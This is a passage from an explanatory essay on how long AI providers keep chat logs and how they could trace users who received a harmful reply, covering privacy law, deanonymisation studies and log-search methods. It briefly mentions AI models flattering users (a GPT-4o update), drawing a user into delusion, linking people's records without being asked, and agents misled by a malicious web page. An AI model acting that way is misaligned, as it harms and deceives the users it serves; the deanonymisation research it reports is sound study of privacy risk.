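Microsoft warns in its guidance that AI systems often have "minimal logging, restricted retention, anonymized inputs", and that each makes it harder to establish what a user saw, what data the model used or how an attacker manipulated it. It advises companies to settle the conflict between privacy and investigation before an incident, because time pressure won't make the decision easier. A shorter companion page, Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems*, calls for compromise in both directions and a documented retention policy. Neither page suggests how many days to keep data.

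The guidance divides the response into three stages: stopping the harm in the first hour, looking for related cases over the next 24 hours, and then fixing the source. It also tells teams to decide in advance whom they will inform. But the stages are meant to prevent further harmful outputs, and none includes a search for people who have already received one. A company could follow all three and still not have kept the fields it needs to find the users it wants to warn.

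In early August 2025, users began complaining that Anthropic's model Claude was giving worse answers, and the company eventually found three separate bugs. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published that September, describes them. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third was a compiler fault that could make the model miss the most probable next word. Anthropic reports no injuries from these bugs, but finding them was much like finding a harmful output.

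Anthropic gives figures for affected requests only for the routing bug. The bug affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 on 5 August. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

The bug affected a much larger share of users than of requests. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. A small fault rate can affect many people if each of them sends many requests. If the rate were a constant 0.8% and each request were independent, a user who sent 45 requests would have about a 30% chance of meeting the bug at least once, since 1 − 0.992⁴⁵ ≈ 0.30. But the rate changed, and the requests weren't independent. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-ups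 tended to go there too, so some users were affected much more than others. Counting affected users requires a record of which account's requests went to which server, but not the text of any messages.

Diagnosis was slow partly because Anthropic's privacy controls limit when engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users haven't submitted as feedback. So engineers couldn't examine the conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs. But Anthropic blames its own tests more, because they were too noisy to detect the decline. The three bugs also produced different symptoms on different platforms, and Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. The case is good evidence that privacy controls can slow an investigation, but it doesn't show how many days they added.

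It also shows that keeping a conversation and letting people read it are separate decisions. The obstacle Anthropic describes in this case was access. After a company discovers a fault, it can relax an access rule, with a second person's approval and a record of who read what, but it can't reverse a deletion. That is a reason to prefer strict access rules to very short retention, although a stored conversation, unlike a deleted one, can always be stolen or demanded by a court.

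### European law pulls both ways

The EU's AI Act will require providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to build in automatic recording of events (Article 12). Providers and deployers, the organisations that use the systems, will each have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it (Articles 19 and 26).

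None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, which the National Law Review dates to 24 July 2026, postponed them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the part of the Act that contains all three articles will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as medical devices. According to the Data Protection Report (2026), the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards on how to comply.

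Even then, the duties may not cover the drug example. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose, and providers of general chatbots usually disclaim medical purposes. Google, for example, tells Gemini users not to rely on it for diagnosis or treatment. The Act requires a log of events relevant to risks and monitoring, which doesn't necessarily include the full text of each reply. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* that a company building a high-risk product on another company's model is responsible for compliance. That company would be unwise to rely on the model provider's 30-day log to meet a six-month duty.

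The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, by contrast limits what a company can keep. Its minimisation rule allows a company to process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Its storage rule forbids keeping data in a form that identifies people for longer than that purpose requires. A provider that wanted to keep every chat for two years in case one turned out to be dangerous would have to justify keeping so much for so long, which would be hard when almost all of the chats are harmless.

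The two laws are formally compatible, because Articles 19 and 26 let other EU law, particularly data protection law, override the six-month minimum. Each company still has to judge how much logging its risks justify. The storage rule also gives companies an incentive to remove identifying details and keep the text, since this can satisfy the rule even though the text alone may still identify someone. A company that does this keeps the most intimate part of the record but loses the contact address it needs to send a warning.

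### An exposure with no incubation period

The designers of contact-tracing apps could base the retention period on the biology of the disease. Health authorities generally treated 14 days as the longest likely time between catching COVID-19 and developing symptoms. After that, a contact had either fallen ill or was very unlikely to, and a warning would have achieved nothing. The apps could therefore delete their records after two or three weeks and lose little of use.

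A harmful output has no such limit. In Ojewale and colleagues' mortgage scenario, the bank learns of the problem months later, after a customer who followed the chatbot's advice complains. In another, a hospital's note-writing assistant may have left out follow-up appointments, and the safety office notices a cluster of delayed ones several months after launch. Both cases are invented, but the delays are plausible. A patient can't notice a missing appointment until its absence has had consequences, and the safety office can't recognize a pattern from one delayed appointment.

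A provider that deletes conversations quickly may be unable to find many of the people who received a harmful reply. If a fault produces harmful replies at a steady rate for 90 days before anyone notices, a provider that keeps conversations for 30 days can find only a third of them. If nobody notices for 180 days, the share falls to a sixth. The people it can't find are the earliest recipients, who have had the longest time to act on the advice. Under a 30-day limit, the first conversations affected by Anthropic's routing bug would have been due for deletion on 4 September, the day the company deployed the fix.

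But late discovery doesn't justify keeping everything forever, because warnings also lose their value. A warning about undercooked chicken is useless a week after dinner. A warning about a medicine is useful for as long as the person takes it, which may be years, and one about a mortgage may be useful for decades. With an infection, it takes little time to discover an exposure and a warning helps for only a short time, so one retention period could work for everybody. With AI outputs, both times vary with the subject, so any single retention period will be too long for most conversations and too short for a few.

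### Other ways to set a limit

A provider could instead set the retention period by how severe the harm could be, as Ezell and colleagues suggest for logs of agents that handle money. This works best when the provider can judge the severity from the product alone. A pharmacy could keep its chatbot's records for a year, for example, and a restaurant could keep them for a week. The provider of a general chatbot would have to sort users' conversations by subject, and a label such as "asked about antidepressants" is itself sensitive. It would also keep the most private conversations the longest.

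Another option is to delete the text early and keep a minimal record for longer, with only the time, the model version and a contact address. Anthropic's rule for flagged chats, which keeps the text for two years and the scores for seven, follows this pattern for a different purpose. For a fault like the routing bug, a minimal record that also named the server would be nearly enough. It would help little in the drug example, because everyone who had one of the 200 million conversations used the faulty version, and the company might as well issue a public notice.

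Adding a rough subject label would help. Suppose 1% of those conversations were about medicines. The provider could then send a warning for two million conversations to reach the 20,000 that contained the bad advice, so one warning in 100 would be relevant instead of one in 10,000. But the provider would also have a long-lived list of people who had asked about medicines. Any detail that narrows the search also makes the record more revealing, so the split reduces the loss of privacy without eliminating it.

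A third possibility is to keep the normal retention period short and suspend deletion when a fault is suspected. The providers' terms leave some room for this. OpenAI, for instance, may keep API abuse logs beyond 30 days where that is reasonably necessary to protect a third party from harm. A company could suspend deletion even on a weak suspicion. Complaints about Claude rose sharply on 29 August 2025, and a company with 30 days of records that suspended deletion that day would have saved everything since 30 July, which covers the entire period of the routing bug. It could limit the suspension to one model and delete the records if the suspicion proved wrong.

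This would work for faults that produce early complaints, as Claude's did. It would fail in the hospital scenario, where nobody suspects a fault for months. A service whose mistakes are serious and slow to appear would therefore still need a longer retention period from the start. The approach would also need a rule about who can suspend deletion and for how long, because otherwise a company that always suspected some fault would never delete anything.

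## What stored conversations reveal about a person

A contact-tracing phone could broadcast its random codes to everyone nearby because the codes contained no information about its owner. A stored AI conversation can reveal personal information even if the provider replaces the account name with a random number, because people mention their jobs, towns, illnesses and relatives when they ask for help. A reader might use those details to infer something else about the user, such as their age or religion, or to work out who the user is.

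### The AOL search logs

In August 2006, the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by more than 650,000 users for researchers to study. It had replaced each user's name with a number. Five days later, a New York Times article, *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749* (Barbaro and Zeller, 2006), identified one user as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. She had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, several people called Arnold, and "numb fingers". AOL had already withdrawn the file, but others had copied it, and copies are still online.

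A reporter identified the AOL user by combining her searches, since no single one was enough. AOL had put the same number on three months of them, so anyone could read them together. Tracing apps prevent this kind of linking by changing their codes. The reporter still had to read the searches and follow them up, which few people would do for 650,000 strangers.

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested whether an AI agent could identify AOL users from their search histories, as the reporter had. They excluded histories in which users had looked up their own names, then chose 40 with repeated searches related to the same places, jobs or interests. An agent with web access identified 10 of the 40 users, counting only cases the researchers could confirm from public evidence. This 25% success rate doesn't apply to AOL users in general, because the researchers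 chose histories with many clues.

### What a model can guess

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They deleted messages in which people stated facts such as their age, gender or religion, then asked a freely downloadable model to guess each person's country, gender and age bracket from the rest. They scored the guesses with F1, which combines how often a guess is right with how many members of each group the model finds, and is 1 for perfect guessing. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket, while always guessing the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. When the model got the country or gender right, it typically needed only the first 5% of a person's messages.

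Some of the guesses were easy, since writing in Portuguese points to Brazil. The model also relied on stereotypes. It mistook about half of the women for men, often because they had asked about technical subjects. It didn't place any of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. A provider that used such guesses to decide whom to warn about a drug that is dangerous in pregnancy would miss many of the women who needed the warning.

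Age, gender and country don't identify anyone by themselves, and other records can reveal personal details too. Zaman and Garimella also had Google and YouTube histories for 212 of the Indian volunteers. The chats were the best guide to age, education and voting preference, while searches were better for gender, religion and income.

### From clues to a name

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which its AI interviewer had asked professionals how they used AI. The company had redacted some details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) found 24 interviews with scientists that mentioned a published work, and used a model with web search to match six of the interviews to the work. Some of the works were theses, which have only one author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed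 to the release of their raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

Scientists are unusually easy to identify because they publish detailed descriptions of their work. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) extended the test to all 1,250 interviews. For 43 people, or 3.4%, repeated runs kept producing the same name. Wen and Li had no list of the true names, so they couldn't tell how many of the 43 names were correct.

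To measure how accurately AI can identify people from interviews, researchers generated 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The five best AI configurations named the right person in 47% to 48% of them. Three models could name 15% to 28% from their training alone, without searching the web. The rates would be lower for the general public, because everyone in the sample had a web page about them. Within the sample, the models confidently and correctly named about half of the professors but only 6% of the actors, whose film credits overlap with those of many colleagues.

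The evidence from ordinary chats is thinner. Ko and colleagues took 1,916 ChatGPT sessions from their own research group, picked out 30 that touched on private matters, and masked names, email addresses and file paths. Their agent correctly named one member of the group, which had at most 12 people. Most of the other sessions only narrowed the search to a broad set of people. But the models in that study are about a year old, and newer ones are much better at identifying people. On one set of Wen and Li's transcripts, a small model from April 2025 named 42% of the people and a model from July 2026 named 95%.

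An AI provider has an advantage over these outsiders because it already holds other conversations under the user's real account. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) simulated a provider that receives an unnamed conversation and looks for the known user whose past chats resemble it most. In tests on two collections of real conversations, the method correctly linked at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of about 30 known users of coding agents, and for up to about 10% of 500 to 1,500 known users of a general chatbot.

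At those settings the method also wrongly recognised 10% of the people it had no earlier chats from. Suppose 1,000 people send nameless conversations to the general chatbot, and the provider has earlier chats from half of them. The method would correctly link about 50 known users and wrongly link about 50 unknown ones, so at most half of its matches would be right. That is far too unreliable for deciding whom to warn about their medication, though it might be enough for a snoop who can check the matches another way. Google and Anthropic also keep long-lived copies of chats without account details, but removing those details may be partly reversible if the same user still has saved chats.

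### What anonymising costs the investigator

Removing the account name from a stored conversation is the simplest protection, but it leaves all the clues to the person's identity in the text. It also makes it impossible to warn the person, as with the providers' de-identified copies.

Redaction software can only remove clues it recognises. It is good at finding names of people, companies and places, but Wen and Li observe that much of the identifying information is in ordinary phrases, such as a job description next to a project and a time span. They tested several defences on 143 transcripts that at least one model had identified.

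| Change to the transcript | People correctly named, average of 12 configurations |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Mask names of people, places and organisations | 62.0% |
| Mask names, then paraphrase | 45.9% |
| Cut the passages that a model trained on earlier attacks marks as risky | 35.1% |
| Replace personal details with plausible false ones | 34.2% |

After masking, the most successful model could still name 85% of the people. The stronger defences damage the evidence. If software has changed a patient's age or illness, nobody can use the transcript to judge whether a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose. Cutting passages is safer, but a passage that identifies someone, such as a mention of a rare disease, may also be the reason the advice was dangerous.

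Pseudonyms replace account names with codes but leave the text of the conversations intact. If the provider keeps a separate table of which code belongs to which account, it can still warn people, but anyone who obtains the table can undo the protection. A lasting code also links all of a person's conversations, which is how Thelma Arnold was exposed. Using a new code for each conversation removes that link, but then the investigator can't count the people affected. Even without a shared code, Pham and colleagues could group nameless conversations by author much better than chance, and rewriting the text to disguise people's style hardly reduced the number of users they could link to an account.

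In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured both sides of this trade-off in the records of AI agents. In one of their examples, an agent should have delivered 64 records belonging to customer A but delivered 16 belonging to customer B. To find the fault, an engineer needs to know that the two customers differ, but not who they are. The researchers made several versions of the record of each run, had a program propose a repair from each version, applied the repair and checked the new output. They also checked whether another program could recover the customer's identifier.

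| Version of the record | Faulty runs with correct output afterwards (of 210) | Runs that exposed the customer's identifier (of 240) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 210 | 240 |
| Email addresses and similar patterns blanked out | 140 | 163 |
| Fields known to hold identities deleted | 140 | 226 |
| Only counts, settings and similar technical data | 115 | 0 |
| Statements of whether the records match the request | 210 | 0 |
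| New pseudonyms for each run | 210 | 0 |

Twenty of the 210 outputs were correct before any repair. Both kinds of redaction did badly on both measures. They replaced or deleted the two customers' identifiers, so the repair program could no longer compare them, and they often missed an email address that the agent had encoded in a notification.

Despite the zeros, an attacker who knew how many records each customer had could identify the customer in 97 of the 240 runs, whichever version they saw. Deleting certain counts from the version with matching statements stopped that attack without preventing any repairs. On a separate set of 42 faults, a second repair program repaired all 42 with pseudonyms and 39 with matching statements.

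Xu and colleagues used invented customers and three simple workflows, in which identities came in a few known formats. Conversations have no such formats, so the results probably don't carry over to a chat about somebody's divorce. The matching statements could still be useful for tracing. A pharmacy app could record that a reply contradicted its own database of drug interactions, then delete the reply. But somebody would have to choose that comparison before anyone knew of a fault, and the app would have no record of a harmful reply about something else.

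An AI system that helps with an investigation can identify people without being asked to. Ko and colleagues gave models two small tables that had one person in common and asked a routine business question about them. Claude 4.5 linked that person's records in 77% of cases and GPT-5 in 13%. An instruction to protect privacy cut these rates to 7% and zero, and modestly reduced how often the models completed the task. But when the request was to find a particular person's records, which an investigator sometimes has a legitimate reason to do, the instruction cut Claude's completion rate from 99% to 45%.

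### Proximity data and mundane chats

The proximity data in this comparison are harmless only because of how the apps are designed. Wen and Li cite earlier research in which a few points in space and time were enough to single out a person in location records. Even film ratings can single someone out. Given two of a person's ratings, with the stars and dates slightly wrong, GPT-5 picked the right person out of 1,000 in 79% of Ko and colleagues' trials.

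Anyone who could link phones' changing identifiers over several weeks could see which phones spend every night together, and so who lives with whom. They could also see who visits a clinic or which official has been meeting a journalist. Proximity data are worse for privacy than conversations in this respect, because a journalist's source can avoid mentioning a meeting to a chatbot, but the phone still records it. Conversations are also more ambiguous, since a question about poisons may come from a novelist. An AI log can contain some of both kinds of data, because the IP address and time of each request show roughly where the user was.

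Most conversations are also fairly dull. Zaman and Garimella found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages, and that count is generous because they told their classifier to assume that users were asking about themselves. The largest category was work and education. By their figures, about 1.3% of all messages mentioned physical health and about 0.5% mentioned mental health.

Dull conversations can still identify people. The coding sessions in Pham and colleagues' study were probably the least intimate of these records, yet they were the easiest to link to the people who wrote them, partly because each person had more sessions and there were fewer people to choose from. The average conversation is also a poor guide to what tracing exposes, since a search for bad drug advice returns conversations about people's medicines.

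### Do people hold back?

If people avoid sensitive questions because they think someone may read them, storing conversations does harm even when nobody opens them. The best-known measurement of this effect is Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016), which compared traffic to Wikipedia articles on sensitive subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed mass internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Views of 48 articles on topics such as car bombs and the Taliban fell by nearly 30%, according to The Washington Times (2016). Other events may have contributed, and an earlier study of Google searches, described in Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified*, found a dip that lasted only a few months. The Wikipedia readers also had a government to fear, whereas most chatbot users, if they think about being read at all, presumably think of a company.

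In experiments, people have mostly failed to withhold sensitive details from chatbots. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) observed ten people doing tasks with material that contained such details. Eight showed no sign of protecting the details until an on-screen panel pointed them out, after which some began removing them by hand. *Disclose with Care* (2026), an experiment with 188 people, also found that participants overshared when a chatbot interviewed them on a sensitive topic. Those who could edit the transcript afterwards with an AI's help left fewer identifying details in it. Both studies tested the effect of help with privacy, but neither measured what people stop asking when they learn that a company keeps their chats.

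People's own accounts give mixed evidence on whether they hold back from chatbots. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users and found that 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, yet nearly half said they had discussed their health with ChatGPT. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), one participant said that being able to delete past chats would allow "complete and total honesty", while another felt heard because the chatbot remembered their story. In the legal study *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You* (2026), Christakis treats self-censorship as an established harm. The experiments don't support that much confidence, although most of them wouldn't include people who already avoid asking chatbots sensitive questions.

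People may disclose less when they know their chats are stored. Even a small effect could matter for tracing, because it would probably be largest for the subjects where a wrong answer does the most damage. If a woman doesn't mention her pregnancy, the log won't show that the advice she got was dangerous for her. A provider could measure the effect by telling a random half of its new users how long it keeps their chats, then comparing how often each half asks about health. To make that comparison, it would have to sort everyone's conversations by subject.

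## Searching the logs for a harmful output

Once a provider knows that a model had a fault, it can look for the affected users by listing every reply from the faulty version or server, or by searching for replies that contain the bad advice. Listing the replies is the better place to start because it can often be done without using their text.

### Following the fault

Engineers work out which model version was faulty and when it was running, then search the database for accounts that used it during that time. Nobody reads the conversations, so the search would work even if the provider had already deleted them.

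A search by version can be too narrow. According to The Decoder, when OpenAI withdrew the overly flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, it went back to the March version, which also had a sycophancy problem. A search limited to the few days the update was live would miss similar replies from before and after.

The same method works for faults outside the model. If a malicious web page misled some AI agents, the provider can list the sessions in which an agent fetched that page.

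The list is useful only if the fault affected a small share of users or harmed most of those it affected. Neither is true in the drug example, where the list would contain all 200 million conversations. To narrow the list, the provider has to search their text.

### Following the content

The simplest text search looks for an exact match. This works if the harmful part is always the same, such as a wrong phone number for a poison helpline, but it works badly for the drug advice because the model's wording varies from one answer to the next.

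Near-duplicate matching allows for small changes. A program splits each reply into overlapping sequences of, say, three words and calculates

similarity = sequences found in both replies ÷ different sequences found in either

The table compares four invented replies with the first one.

| Reply | Similarity to the first | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, it is safe to take these two medicines together. | 1 | Yes |
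| Yes, it is safe to take these two drugs together. | 0.60 | Yes |
| No, it is not safe to take these two medicines together. | 0.42 | No |
| People often combine them without any problem. | 0 | Yes |

The correct warning scores higher than one of the dangerous replies because this method compares words and ignores meaning. But the method is fast, because the program can compare short lists of numbers instead of texts. For each reply, the program puts every sequence through a hash function, which turns it into a number, and keeps only the smallest number. The chance that two replies have the same smallest number equals their similarity. If the program repeats this with 100 different hash functions, two replies with a similarity of 0.6 will agree on about 60 of the 100 numbers.

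Embeddings come closer to comparing meaning. An embedding is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a model calculates from a text, in such a way that texts with related meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two lists, a and b:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

A search with embeddings would probably find the fourth reply if the program included the user's question, since "them" doesn't name a drug. But it would probably also rank the correct warning highly, because all four replies are about the same subject. An index of everyone's embeddings sorts conversations by subject, so a provider that kept one after the search would have a new sensitive record.

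The last method is a classifier, a program that takes a user's question and the model's reply and determines whether the reply calls the drug combination safe. A general language model can do this if someone writes a prompt for it. Engineers can test the classifier without opening anyone's conversations by asking the withdrawn version of the model about the two drugs a few thousand times and labeling its answers.

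Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a piece for the Knight First Amendment Institute, written while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, that nobody could fully automate the detection of harmful replies, because a company that could would simply prevent them. AI could flag medical conversations, but an expert would have to decide whether the advice was wrong. Tracing is easier in this respect, because an expert has already identified the false statement and a classifier only has to recognise it.

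They also thought that analysing every conversation would cost too much. That is probably no longer true for a simple question. If the average conversation has 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) and a small model costs ten cents per million tokens, scanning all 200 million conversations would cost $20,000. Expense now does much less to limit how often a company can search everyone's conversations.

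### How many flags are right

A classifier can miss a harmful reply or flag a harmless one. Suppose that it has 95% sensitivity, so it flags 95 of every 100 harmful conversations, and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so it also flags one in every 1,000 harmless ones. On all 200 million conversations, it gives

20,000 × 0.95 = 19,000 correct flags

199,980,000 × 0.001 = 199,980 false flags

Only about 9% of the flags are correct. The classifier is accurate, but there are 9,999 harmless conversations for each harmful one, so its small error rate produces far more false flags than true ones. Manual contact tracing largely avoids this problem because it starts with people the patient remembers meeting, many of whom were exposed.

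The provider can do better by first removing clearly irrelevant conversations. Suppose a filter looks for the names of both drugs, including brand names and common misspellings, and finds 400,000 conversations. It keeps 19,800 of the 20,000 harmful ones and misses the other 200, perhaps because those users uploaded a photo of the packets. The classifier then correctly flags 18,810 conversations and wrongly flags about 380, so 98% of its flags are correct.

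That calculation optimistically assumes that the false-positive rate stays at 0.1% after filtering. A classifier is unlikely to mistake a poem or a tax question for drug advice. Most of its mistakes will be in conversations about the two drugs, which the filter keeps. The last row of the table instead assumes a false-positive rate of 5% in the filtered set.

| Search | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Harmful conversations missed |
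|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on everything | 19,000 | 199,980 | 9% | 1,000 |
| Filter, then classifier | 18,810 | 380 | 98% | 1,190 |
| Filter, then classifier with more errors | 18,810 | 19,010 | 50% | 1,190 |

In the worst case, all 199,980 false flags from the full search would be in conversations that name both drugs. The filter would then remove none of them, and about 9% of flags would still be correct. A provider therefore has to measure the error rate on the filtered conversations. Engineers' test questions would help, but real users write less tidily, so someone would probably have to read a sample. A random sample of 1,000 filtered conversations would contain about 50 harmful ones and 950 others.

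False flags also take time to review. If reviewers spent two minutes on each flag, the full search would take about 7,300 hours, or nine working days for a team of 100. With the filter and the lower error rate, the same team would finish in about six and a half hours. Because warnings are urgent, reducing false flags matters for safety as well as privacy.

The filter reduces how many conversations people read, but the software still has to scan all 200 million to find the 400,000. The filter also produces a list of conversations about the two drugs, 95% of which contain no bad advice. The provider should delete that list when the search is over.

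### Is scanning itself a loss of privacy?

In this example, software would scan 199.6 million conversations and set them aside. People disagree about whether the users who wrote them have lost any privacy.

One view is that people lose privacy only when another person learns something about them. A spam filter processes every email, but few people feel that anyone has read their mail. Under this view, the drug search affects the privacy only of users whose conversations reach a reviewer. OpenAI has planned a similar division between automated checks and human review. While resisting a demand from The New York Times for users' chats, it said it would build "fully automated systems to detect safety issues" and send only serious misuse and critical risks, such as threats to someone's life, to a small team of vetted reviewers. It also planned to encrypt messages so that not even OpenAI could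 read them, which would presumably require some checks to run on the user's device.

The opposing view is that privacy means control over what others can find out, so a company that can search everyone's conversations for anything has taken some of that control, even if it has run only one search so far. Critics made a practical version of this argument in 2025, after OpenAI said that it might report users to the police for threatening others. Futurism collected their reactions, including warnings that technology companies have often expanded surveillance under public, corporate and government pressure. The AI developer Charles McGuinness cited Edward Snowden's revelations and thought it reasonable to suspect that ChatGPT was forwarding "interesting" material to the US government. These arguments rely on precedent and don't show that OpenAI was doing anything of the kind.

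The first view is persuasive for a single search with a fixed question, because a user whose recipe request was scanned and discarded is no worse off. But unlike a spam filter, a drug-advice classifier can be used to find people planning an abortion or a strike if someone types a different question. The provider would still have that tool after the emergency, though it could limit the danger by requiring a second person to approve each question, recording every search and publishing the number of searches.

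Even before anyone reads a flagged conversation, the company learns from the flag that a particular account probably asked about two particular drugs. In the unfiltered search, about 200,000 of these flags would be wrong, and a careless company might leave them on people's accounts.

### Who reads conversations at OpenAI

People already read some ChatGPT conversations for other reasons. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies to real users, in order to improve later replies, for example by making the model less flattering. The contractors sometimes see whole conversations. They don't see usernames, and OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first but acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve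 its models.

Three days later, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026) reported that summaries from ChatGPT's memory feature, which carries information about a user between chats, can provide extra context even without the username. Such a summary could undo much of the benefit of hiding the name, since it combines the kind of details that let a reporter identify Thelma Arnold. Users can turn off the setting that lets OpenAI train on their chats, but this doesn't remove earlier chats that were already eligible.

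A separate group reviews conversations for safety. In 2025, OpenAI said that if it detected a user planning to harm others, a small trained team would review the conversation and could ban the account or, if the threat was imminent, refer the case to the police. It did not then refer self-harm cases to the police, because of the "uniquely private nature" of ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI (2025) also said that it might notify a teenager's parents if its software and trained reviewers detected signs of serious self-harm, and that it would share only the information needed to protect the teenager.

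Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of safety reviewers who had to go through millions of messages and couldn't keep up. Sarah, a former reviewer, felt as if she read people's diaries for a living. Reviewers therefore learned intimate things about many users, often too late to help them.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article reprinted by Khaleej Times, reports that for part of 2025 OpenAI's investigators were not yet searching chats for signs of self-harm or psychological distress either. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, analysed the chats of a man named Brooks, whom ChatGPT had drawn into a delusion. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* suggests that OpenAI's own safety classifiers would have flagged the conversation, though it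 was unclear whether the company was using them on ChatGPT at the time. Adler wanted OpenAI to scan its products for users at risk.

None of this review would find the recipients in the drug example. The safety team looks for dangerous or distressed users, so it would miss someone who politely asks about two medicines. The Project Lily contractors judge the replies, so one of them might notice the bad advice, but they see only some of the conversations and don't know whose they are. To trace the advice, a provider would have to check the replies, as the contractors do, and link them to accounts, as the safety team can. That combined search would reveal more than either group sees now.

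### Counting without finding anyone

A provider can avoid most of this if it only wants to know how common a harmful reply is. Anthropic's system for such questions is called Anthropic Insights, and was previously known as Clio, according to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes how it works.

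1. A researcher writes a fixed set of questions, such as whether the assistant disagrees with the user at any point.
2. Claude answers the questions for each conversation in a sample.
3. Software adds up the multiple-choice and numerical answers. It groups similar open-ended answers into clusters, and Claude writes a short description of each cluster.
4. The system drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts.
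5. The researcher receives the totals and descriptions, but no conversations.

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, use the system. Each received results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May. Anthropic first tried each group's questions on a public collection of chats, then ran the searches on its own servers and had staff check every cluster description. It removed or redacted between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters, in some cases because they described how users had got around its safeguards.

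Anthropic also hired specialists at Imperial College London to test privacy. They had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to identify someone from the results, and they failed. They linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the cluster's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy violation, since many unrelated people use the project, but it plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially.

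The test is good evidence that the published results are safe, but Anthropic explicitly excluded its own handling of conversations from the test. Software still processed about 750,000 private chats, so people who object to scanning would object to this too.

Leaving out small clusters doesn't always hide them. If 100 conversations fall into three categories, and the results show 70% in one and 29% in another, the remaining conversation must be in the third. Anthropic, which gives this example, treats such an inference as harmful only if it leads to a fact about an identifiable person or group.

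Raising the minimum would make rare faults harder to detect. If one conversation in 10,000 contained the bad drug advice, a sample of 250,000 would include about 25. A cluster that small could easily fall below the minimum, and the privacy protection would then hide the fault. A provider could avoid this by asking directly about the two drugs and drawing a larger sample, but only if it already suspected the problem.

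The answers can also be wrong. Anthropic warns that if a question asks Claude to find a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however trivial, and that its descriptions sometimes assume the worst. Anthropic recommends always allowing an answer such as "nothing notable". It withdrew one set of Oxford's results because a badly worded question had probably produced misleading descriptions. Captain Compliance points out that outside researchers couldn't have confirmed this by reading the chats.

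It is possible to correct a count for known errors without knowing which flags are wrong:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the drug example, the classifier flags 0.10949% of all conversations. With a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the formula gives a true share of 0.01%, or 20,000 conversations. The fault is so rare that mismeasuring the false-positive rate as 0.09% would roughly double the estimate, to about 41,000.

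Having people check the flags in a random sample is safer. In a sample of one million conversations, the classifier alone would flag about 95 harmful conversations and 1,000 harmless ones. If the provider applied the filter first, and assuming the lower error rate, reviewers would have only about 100 conversations to read.

OpenAI published a larger count in October 2025. It estimated that 0.15% of active users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent (Edwards, 2025, *OpenAI data suggests 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly*). It also estimated that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show heightened emotional reliance on ChatGPT (Particle News). With 800 million weekly users, those shares come to 1.2 million, 560,000 and 1.2 million people, though some may be in more than one group.

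These estimates depend heavily on the classifier, and OpenAI designed its own measurements. If 0.15% of users really showed signs of suicidal intent, a classifier with the error rates from the drug example would flag 0.24% of them all, and about two in five of those flags would be wrong. OpenAI may have corrected for such errors, but the percentages alone don't show how well.

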